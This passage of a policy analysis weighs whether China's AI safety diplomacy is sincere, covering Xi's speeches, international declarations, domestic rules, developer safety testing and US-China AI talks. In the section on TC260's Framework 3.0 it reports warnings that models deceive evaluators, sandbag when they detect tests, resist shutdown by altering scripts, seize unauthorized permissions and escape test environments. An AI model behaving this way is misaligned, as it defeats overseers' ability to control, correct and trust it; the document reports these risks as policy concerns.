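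In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) also compared AI to a horse, but hoped it would gallop "with both speed and stability". He wanted laws, technical monitoring and emergency plans. A country could adopt all of these without slowing its AI development.

This record does not fit well with the accusation that China uses safety diplomacy to slow the United States. The Stockholm Appeal demanded a ban on the atomic bomb, but China has made no such demand about frontier AI. Beijing might still leave that to scholars or state media. Zeng signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, according to MIRI, but so did many Americans.

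The missing request is also some evidence against the view that Chinese leaders are deeply afraid of AI. A government that expected a catastrophe soon would have reason to ask for a pause, or at least for limits that applied to everyone. The four texts read more like the work of a government that wants AI quickly but under control.

### Access to technology

All four texts object to American technology policy. Zhang accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and of maliciously obstructing others. The Initiative opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The Action Plan asks more mildly for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", and Xi asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept".

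Sihao Huang, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, thought Beijing's own interests showed most clearly here. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Huang argued that China had borrowed British and American language on testing and risk while using the Initiative to protect its access to AI and its national sovereignty. All four texts therefore support McGuire's view that China wants chips. But Beijing complained openly and did not make its safety proposals conditional on an end to export controls.

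Open source is a harder test of Beijing's priorities, because safety and advantage can conflict there. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has warned that this helps malicious users. But free models win Chinese companies customers abroad. China promoted open source in the Initiative, the Action Plan and Xi's speech. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concluded that China was not ready to abandon open source despite its safety concerns. She sees an opportunity for Beijing to make the world dependent on Chinese technology.

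So far, Beijing has mostly favored the option that brings it influence. It may still care about safety, since outside researchers can also examine an open model for flaws. In the same forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentioned media reports that Beijing might restrict access to some Chinese open models. Chinese companies would lose foreign users as a result, so such a restriction would be better evidence of concern about safety than a speech. But she cautioned that the motive could be fear of leaking know-how.

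### Who makes the rules

In 2023 Beijing supported talks on a new UN institution to govern AI. By July 2026 it had its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai that will follow the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

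The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the 29 founders. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). Schaefer calls the organization a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organizations had little success, and she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes this one is different.

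According to the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, the organization's main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make systems work together and support open source. None of these functions would restrain a developer. They would help Chinese companies if the common standards resembled Chinese ones, as Wong and Fedasiuk fear.

The Action Plan contains one idea that could lead toward verification. It encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" with developing ones. Mutual recognition normally means that countries accept each other's test results. That could spread good testing methods, but it could also let a Chinese model enter a foreign market on the basis of a Chinese test. The Initiative calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but does not say who would review it. The Soviet counterproposal of 1946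 was similarly vague about inspection.

### "Safety", "security" and "loss of control"

The official English version of the Initiative never uses the word "safety". Huang noticed that it translated *anquan* as "security", although earlier Chinese statements had used "safety", and he thought the change might mean a turn toward more practical concerns. "Safety" returned in the Action Plan, and Xi's translators used both words in the same sentence. Counting the English word "safety" is therefore a poor way to track China's concern, because much of the increase from none in October 2023 to a great many in July 2025 came from the translators' choices.

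Xi's reference to "loss of control" (*shikong*) is more informative because the phrase is less ambiguous. Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable", which can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati believes the Shanghai speech was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. Xi had warned of loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but he was referring to future technologies in general.

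She doubts that this shows the kind of fear Western safety researchers have. She thinks Xi's separate mention of "inherent and secondary risks" may be a sign that he worries about flaws in the models themselves. An essay published the day before in the Party's theory journal suggested a broader meaning of human control that included protecting human judgment in a world full of AI.

Xi gave loss of control only part of one sentence near the end of the official English text. He gave more space to promises of training, regional AI centers and a weather warning system for 30 countries. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a government action plan released the same day, with measures on data, computing power, open source and wider use of AI. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks Beijing was addressing developing countries, not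 Washington.

### Signatures

At least seven international declarations on civilian or military AI have been open to both China and the United States since 2023. None of the seven is legally binding.

| Declaration | China | United States | What signers agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Study frontier risks together and develop their own policies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | No | Yes | Help to identify thresholds for severe risk |
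| Paris, February 2025 | Yes | No | Principles of open, ethical, safe and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Principles on access and growth; recognition of voluntary projects |
| The Hague (military), February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Keep discussing responsible military use |
| Seoul (military), September 2024 | No | Yes | Human control, risk assessment and safeguards on weapons of mass destruction |
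| A Coruña (military), February 2026 | No | No | Human responsibility for weapons, testing and clear chains of command |

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), China and the United States acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. Each remained free to decide how to respond under its own laws.

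Governments went further in Seoul. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes a ministerial statement from 27 countries and the European Union. The ministers recognized a role for governments in identifying the point at which a model's risks would become severe, and named the ability to evade human oversight as one such risk. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China attended and joined the discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but did not sign the statement.

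China's absence has several possible explanations. Beijing may have objected to the ministerial statement's mention of human rights, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which also mentions them. The ministerial statement does not contain the phrase "democratic values", which comes from a separate Seoul leaders' declaration that only ten countries and the European Union joined. China may also have stayed out because the ministers promised cooperation among AI safety institutes, and it did not found its own until 2025. Or Beijing may have disliked the idea of outside evaluations and common thresholds.

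Whatever the reason, China's absence from the Seoul statement is hard to reconcile with a campaign to slow America. By signing, Beijing could have pressed Washington to adopt thresholds for severe risk, which might have restrained American laboratories. A government that strongly feared loss of control also had a reason to sign, so the absence counts a little against both explanations.

At the same summit, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. One of these companies was Chinese, and it accepted more restraint than its government did.

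The Biden administration signed every declaration on the list that was presented to it. Its successor declined to sign in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025). China Daily (2025) used the American refusal to promote Xi's Initiative as more relevant than ever. That fits the accusation that China wants to shape the rules, although most governments would have welcomed the same opportunity.

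A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026), which commits them to almost nothing. The signers "take note" of several projects, which the text repeatedly describes as voluntary. The declaration refers to "secure" and "trustworthy" AI but does not contain the word "safety". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

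The United States and China both joined early international efforts on military AI, then moved away from them. In 2023 both endorsed a "call to action" at The Hague, although China said it would rather work through the United Nations, according to South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. (A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, omits China from the 2023 group, but reporting from 2023 includes it.) In 2024 China and about 30 other countries stayed out of a more detailed blueprint that the United States supported, according to *International Guidelines for Military AI*.

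Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration on military AI at the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed at first, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, points to bad relations between China and the United States and new tensions between the United States and Europe. Governments also left out a proposal for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. In 2025, every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about AI and nuclear risk, even though Xi and Biden had agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

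China signed the four broadest declarations and did not sign the three with more specific requests. The pattern suggests that Beijing likes to be seen taking part but avoids detailed commitments in forums it does not control. Seven declarations are a small sample, though, and Beijing's stated preference for the United Nations could explain some of the refusals.

Signing a nonbinding text commits a government to almost nothing, so China's four signatures are weak evidence of good faith. A refusal may reveal slightly more, because a government that won't sign even a nonbinding text probably objects to something, but the refusal alone does not show what. If China's decision not to sign in Seoul were proof of bad faith, the American decision not to sign in Paris would be too.

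### A promise about disinformation

Few of Beijing's statements are specific enough for an outsider to check. One exception is in the Initiative, where Beijing opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation, intervening in other countries' internal affairs".

Less than a month later, in November 2023, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote of this promise that "China is lying". He studied Chinese manipulation of social media at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. In RAND's *Biden Should Call China's Bluff on Responsible AI* (2023), he cited a Microsoft report that actors linked to China had been experimenting with AI image generators since at least March 2023. The pictures they circulated included a distorted Statue of Liberty. He also described Li Bicheng, a researcher with ties to the Chinese military who had been designing a system for "online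 information deception" since at least 2016 and in 2019 proposed a network of fake accounts run by AI.

All of this happened before Xi announced the Initiative in October 2023. It shows that people working for the Chinese state had the means and the intention to do what Beijing then said it opposed, which makes the promise hard to believe. Only later operations could break that promise, and even then Beijing could reply that it had stated a position without promising to stop anything. Huang links the clause to Chinese officials' worries about losing control of information after ChatGPT appeared, so they may have written it mainly as a complaint about foreign influence in China.

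Beauchamp-Mustafaga wanted Biden to use the promise at his upcoming meeting with Xi in San Francisco, where the two could agree not to use AI to manipulate or influence each other's populations. He expected China to break such a pledge, as he says it broke an earlier one on stealing trade secrets from American companies, and he wanted Washington to be able to hold Beijing publicly accountable afterward. He does not mention the Cold War, but Reagan reasoned similarly in 1986, when he wanted to accept Gorbachev's goal and let the details expose any stunt. The pledge might also have restricted American messages to Chinese audiences.

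Huang gives another example of China's conduct not matching its words. In 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration that called for an end to mass surveillance, even though this would have banned some of its own practices. According to an editor's note on his article, Beijing also called for open-source AI shortly after Chinese regulators blocked Hugging Face, an American website for sharing open AI models.

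If China broke its promises about disinformation or surveillance, that would be a good reason not to rely on a Chinese promise that nobody can verify. It would not show that China is faking its fear of losing control of AI, because a government can gain from disinformation and surveillance but not from an AI system it cannot stop.

### Promising signals or "China first"

MIRI's memo, updated in October 2026, is the fullest case for taking China's statements seriously. Besides the speeches by Zhang and Xi, it quotes Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global framework "as soon as possible". It also cites warnings from Chinese scientists and from China's main AI standards body. Andrew Yao, a leader of China's AI safety institute, has said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

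MIRI's quotations from Zhang and Xi match the official texts but omit some of the context. MIRI quoted Zhang's lines about the wild horse and the stop button but left out his attack on "a certain developed country". It quoted Xi's call to keep AI under human control but not his next sentence, in which he opposed the "overstretching" of national security. An American official who had read only the memo might be surprised by how soon the Chinese side brought up chips at the first meeting.

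It also lists officials and scientists together. Zeng has said that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants, and nothing in the four government texts is nearly as alarming. Several Chinese scientists advise the government, so the scientists' fears are evidence that such ideas reach Beijing, but they don't show that the leadership agrees.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that Beijing wants status and exports. China's 2017 national AI plan listed a stronger international position as the technology's main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. His strongest evidence is an expert commentary that accompanied a recent Chinese safety framework. According to the commentary, the framework would help to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and prepare Chinese AI to expand abroad. Colville expects Beijing to put China's interests ahead of safety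 whenever the two conflict.

The commentary makes the commercial motive hard to deny, because its writer was explaining the policy and not appealing to foreign safety researchers. But wanting to export AI could push Beijing toward either real safety or the appearance of it, since both can help win foreign buyers' trust.

The timing of Xi's remarks doesn't clearly support either side. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observes that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and gave it more attention as the models approached the frontier. A country using fear to hold back a rival that was ahead would have the most reason to sound afraid when it was furthest behind. Zhang did sound alarmed in 2023, but Xi apparently didn't mention loss of control of AI in public until 2026. Xi may have become more worried as China's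 models improved, but China also had better models to sell. Lu says it remains to be seen whether the change in attention is "strategic or opportunistic".

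## What China does about AI risk at home

Comparing what Beijing tells foreigners about AI with what it tells its own people is a fair test of whether its safety diplomacy is a ploy. If the warnings were only a performance for foreigners, officials would have little reason to repeat them in documents written for Chinese companies and regulators. The Communist Party has given different audiences different messages before. In 1950, while it collected signatures for an international peace petition, it told its own propagandists not to say that they opposed war in general.

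The test has weaknesses. The 1950 directive was written for Party workers, while the AI documents are public, and their writers know that foreigners will read them. A Chinese ministry may also exaggerate a danger at home to win money or authority, and a rule that officials describe as AI safety may serve censorship. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the lack of public argument to "control, not consent", so that silence doesn't show that Chinese experts agree with their government.

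### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

Of China's domestic documents, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) comes closest to addressing Western fears of losing control of AI. TC260 writes China's cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party's internet regulator. TC260 released the Framework on 14 September 2026, the same day the foreign ministry dismissed the American debate about AI as fearmongering.

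In the preface, the drafters write that AI has begun to speed up its own progress by improving itself. They call for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Later they warn that a model pursuing a goal may take permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse its users' instructions. They cite industry reports of models that were ordered to shut down but kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Other models detected that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse. In other cases, a model broke out of its test environment into real computer systems to get a better score.

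Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety research organization, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). In September, the Chinese government rejected Amodei's warning abroad while giving Chinese companies a similar one. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if China's safety diplomacy were a ploy.

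The concern has also grown over several years. The first edition, in 2024, concentrated on flaws in the technology and risks in its use. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found more concern in the second edition about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The third edition has a separate category and a long appendix for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

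But the Framework is only partly a domestic document. TC260 published it with a full English translation, and its principles promote the World AI Cooperation Organization. It also calls innovation and development the first priority, and it lists export controls among AI's risks because a foreign government could cut off chips and software. The English version puts this under "Inherent safety risks of AI", where an American reader would hardly expect a complaint about trade. The grouping is more natural in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Beijing makes the same complaint about chips to domestic and foreign audiences, so it did not invent the complaint for negotiations.

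The Framework is also voluntary, though regulators can use it as a yardstick for judging companies, legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in a state television interview reprinted in Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). An official at a CAC technical center conceded that China still lacks regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails (China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

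### Binding rules

China's binding rules mostly deal with more familiar problems. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes its first article on AI, which commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The law also raised penalties, so a network operator can be fined 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if neglecting its security duties has especially serious consequences, and the people responsible can be fined 1 million yuan each. These duties cover network security in general, and the AI article does not require models to pass any test.

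*以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (Zou 2026), a legal scholar's article on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, describes two further sets of rules. The first requires companies to attach visible and hidden labels to AI-generated content. The second is a Supreme People's Court opinion on lawsuits involving AI, issued in September 2026. Under the opinion, creating and using a recognizable digital double of a person without their consent violates that person's rights. An AI company is liable if its model defames someone and the company fails to act promptly after a complaint.

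Since 2022, companies have had to enter certain algorithms in a government register. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the register and security assessments, and it sets content rules. The China Media Project notes that the CAC issues some of these rules in the name of AI safety.

These rules can delay companies and cost them money, but nearly all concern what people do with AI or what a model may write. None would stop a developer from releasing a model that resists shutdown. This may change. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told the Guardian that Beijing turned its attention in 2026 from what AI says to what it does, according to The News International.

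### Researchers and the safety association

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has gone further than the regulators. Its framework for frontier risks sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for dangers that a developer should not accept. The framework draws on the laboratory's "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should improve as fast as capability, which would trace a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. The laboratory can apply the framework to its own models but cannot impose it on Alibaba or DeepSeek.

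Chinese scientists are also publishing more on the subject. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Two months are weak evidence of a trend, but technical papers on model deception seem unlikely to be meant to frighten Congress.

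The China AI Safety and Development Association looks more like diplomacy. Prominent scholars and existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. They described it as China's counterpart to government AI safety institutes such as those in Britain and the United States. The Carnegie Endowment sees the launch as a sign that China has begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks, even as it relies more on AI for economic growth. The association is a network with no authority to inspect a model or delay its release.

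The association's Chinese name means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", while its English name puts safety first. This difference fits the claim that China's safety diplomacy is a ploy, though the founders may simply have preferred how the English name sounded. The association may not matter for long. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new world AI organization would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

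### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released its Framework, the CAC's magazine published an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. His ministry spies abroad and polices political dissent at home. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, gives Chen's six risks in order:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumors, which threatens the political system and its ideology.
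2. AI makes cyberattacks faster, cheaper and easier.
3. Foreign spies collect sensitive data with AI, and careless Chinese users leak it to foreign AI products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI use export controls and closed models to hold others back.
5. Biased or opaque algorithms disturb social order, and the law can't keep up.
6. AI changes warfare, and the side with better algorithms gains the initiative.

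The official's list of six items omits loss of human control, which Xi had raised before an international audience in Shanghai only two months earlier. This omission is the best domestic evidence for the ploy claim, because the official is senior and was writing for Chinese readers.

Chen's job partly explains the omission, since a minister responsible for spies and dissidents will naturally think of them first. The next day, TC260 gave loss of control a prominent place in a document written under the CAC's guidance. The two texts suggest that different parts of the Chinese state worry about different things.

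The essay also lets us compare what China tells domestic and foreign readers. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen, writing in Chinese, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not allege that anyone had used them against China. He also cited the American and Israeli war with Iran as an example of AI in combat. China Daily's English account of the essay, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), does not name the models or mention the war.

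China Daily therefore gave English readers a milder view of the United States, but did not make Chen sound more afraid of AI. It kept his mention of the threat to "political, institutional and ideological security" and his complaint about technology restrictions. The newspaper may have been saving space. It could hardly have hoped to hide the names, because Martin had published them in English the day before.

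Chen proposed a national platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews, faster legislation, and more research on chips and basic software. He did not ask Chinese companies to slow down.

### Control and speed

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), by Channing Lee, offers an explanation for this combination of alarm and haste. Its publisher, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is an American think tank concerned with technological competition with China. Lee argues that Americans debate speed versus safety, asking how fast AI should advance when developers have trouble testing and securing it. The main Chinese debate, in Lee's account, is about speed versus control, because the Party wants AI to spread quickly but worries about losing control of information, data and social order.

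Lee places the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control, and the economic planning commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology on the side of speed. She admits that the division is rough, since the industry ministry helped issue the labeling rules and the CAC oversees the committee behind the Framework. A smaller group of researchers worries about frontier risks but appears to have much less influence than either side.

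Her argument gives Xi's phrase "human control" a different meaning, and she asks whose control he means. Chinese officials may also trust their own power to deal with a dangerous system. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report, Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could shut the system down, cut off the internet and detain whoever was responsible. That would not help much if the system had already copied itself to computers abroad. Leia Wang thinks neither government looks ready for a loss-of-control incident.

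Lee's account fits Chen's essay well, as expected, since she calls the essay her clearest evidence and Chen heads one of the agencies most concerned with control. The November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, published after Lee's, is harder to reconcile with her account. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said it contained the strongest language on existential risk so far in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Control and safety may also be more closely related than Lee's contrast implies, because a party intent on control has a selfish reason to fear AI it can't control.

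### Adoption targets and military plans

The government's largest AI program aims for rapid adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan to spread the technology through the economy, public services and government. The targets, SCSP reports, are for adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. The opening of Chen's essay, translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), presents innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline requirement.

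These targets are weak evidence that Beijing does not fear the most powerful models. A hospital can use AI to schedule operations without making a loss of control more likely. Agents are a better test of Beijing's concern, because TC260 singles them out as a new source of danger while the State Council wants nearly everyone to adopt them. If Beijing postponed the 2027 target until agents could pass safety tests, it would give up something it plainly wants.

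There is a similar conflict over AI self-improvement. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. TC260 warns about where such work could lead, but its guidance does not require either company to stop.

Lee finds little sign of restraint in the public doctrine of the People's Liberation Army. Chinese military writers began to discuss "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout warfare, more than a decade ago, and the government made it a formal objective in 2019. Chen lists military AI as a risk, but his point that the side with better algorithms gains the initiative is mainly a reason to build them. The United States is also putting AI into its armed forces, so a critic who takes China's military plans as proof that its fear of AI is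 insincere would have to call American warnings insincere too.

### What Chinese developers publish

In September 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results "alongside any release over the past year" (Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). The figure comes from *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, Concordia AI's annual report, released through its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. A company can meet this lenient standard by publishing results for a single model.

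Concordia's report is about China, so it includes no American figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all pass by the same measure, because each publishes safety evaluations with its major models. But these are the American leaders, and a fair comparison would need ten American developers, including smaller and less careful ones.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the nearest thing to a common scale. Outside reviewers grade companies on several areas of safety. Anthropic received the highest grade, and three companies failed: DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem. Its grades reflect judgments about many practices, so they can't confirm or refute the count of five in ten.

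Another count looks much worse for China. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those models had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). This is compatible with Concordia's figure, because a company that released 100 models and published safety results for one would meet Concordia's standard but score 1% on SemiAnalysis's. SemiAnalysis also covers a longer period, including years when publishing such results was less common everywhere.

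Neither count includes unpublished tests. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. She thinks Chinese developers worry less about a distant catastrophe than about politically sensitive output, which can quickly get them into trouble with regulators.

Some companies have started to accept outside checks. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed on its fee in advance and published the findings without letting DeepSeek review or veto them. DeepSeek still chose and paid its evaluator, but a company interested only in appearances would probably have kept the right to suppress a bad result.

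CAICT, a state-linked research institute, has also invited companies to enter their models in a series of safety tests. It planned to issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Companies choose whether to enter, so those with the weakest safeguards can stay away. In December, Thorbecke wrote that Chinese companies were finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

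### What the measures cost Beijing

The table applies the test for costly signals to these measures. Its ratings are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Measure | Legal force | Who gives something up | Would a government that did not fear loss of control want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Almost nobody so far | Perhaps, to guide companies and impress foreigners |
| Content rules and security assessments | Binding | Developers, in time and money | Yes, for censorship |
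| Labels and liability for deepfakes | Binding | Developers and platforms | Yes, against fraud |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines | Voluntary | The laboratory, if a model reaches one | Less likely |
| Safety association | None | Almost nobody | Yes, to represent China abroad |
| CAICT's safety tests | Voluntary | Companies that do badly | Perhaps, to help sell Chinese models |

The content rules are the most burdensome measures, but they reveal the least about the government's concern over loss of control, because the Party would want them anyway. The measures that address deception and shutdown have required almost nothing of the government. Still, the Framework is somewhat better evidence of concern than a speech abroad, because it gives Chinese regulators a standard they could later enforce.

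Beijing can already keep a chatbot off the market for political reasons, so it could also require developers to test models for deception and resistance to shutdown, and block those that fail. It has not done so, which suggests that it ranks loss of control below censorship and growth. It may also believe that Chinese models are not yet dangerous enough to need such a rule. Congress has not passed one either, although the leading American laboratories are ahead of China's.

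Beijing has been similarly cautious about restricting open-source models. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot fix every copy, but the committee's guidance does not bar companies from releasing open models.

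## What happened when the two governments talked about AI

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI in at least six official meetings since May 2024. They agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that each should warn the other about serious AI incidents. They announced no limit on how powerful either country's models may become.

| Meeting | Who led it | Result on AI |
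|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | White House, State Department and Chinese foreign ministry officials | An exchange of views |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | AI on the agenda; the main new bodies were for trade |
| New York, September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng | First AI discussion in the trade talks |
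| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | By Bessent's account, human involvement in major military actions |

### Geneva and Lima

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation in Geneva. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. McGuire says Washington sent "leading technical experts" who set out the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

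In its public statement after the meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that it had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, and it called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. But it also listed participants from the science, industry and planning ministries and from the internet regulator, so the delegation was broader than McGuire suggests. Officials from technical ministries are not necessarily technical experts, however. The White House reported that its own side had raised China's misuse of AI, so both delegations brought grievances as well as risks to discuss.

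Biden and Xi met in Lima six months later and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. It required no change in American policy, which had required a human in such decisions since 2022, and there is no public evidence that Beijing had planned to hand them to a machine. But Beijing made the commitment without any relief from American chip export controls, which the Biden administration tightened again about two weeks later.

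McGuire calls the Lima statement "sensible and important" but doubts it can serve as a model. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", since neither government would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

### From Beijing to Washington

Before Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments were reportedly considering a dialogue on AI safety, which McGuire says China had long wanted. The Beijing summit led to a Board of Trade, where officials negotiate tariffs. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks and a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods among the combined results of the Beijing and Washington summits.

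In September, a few days before Xi's state visit, Bessent and He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. The Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

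A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called this the first AI dialogue between the two men as heads of the trade talks, CCTV News reported. Security officials and diplomats had led the discussion in Geneva, but the two governments have since moved AI into the trade talks, where the same officials bargain over tariffs. McGuire had instead advised limiting the dialogue to safety. Washington and Beijing both accepted the change, which makes it harder to tell a safety proposal from an opening bid in the trade talks.

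The leaders' agreement followed on 25 September. In its fact sheet, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" in almost the same words. Both governments also promised a communication channel for incidents. The Americans said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while the Chinese government and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said "in" November.

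According to the Chinese account, which Lonergan also quotes, Xi told Trump that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which "must be kept under human control". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### Whether the dialogue met in November

The Chinese side seems to have left substantive discussion for November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian, cites people involved in the negotiations as saying that there was too little time in September. The commentary doesn't mention chips. It proposes three subjects: a shared scale for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries. In discussing the risk scale, it raises the question of which kinds of model behavior should count as a serious loss of control.

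On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily. Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue. A week later the talks had not yet been held, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

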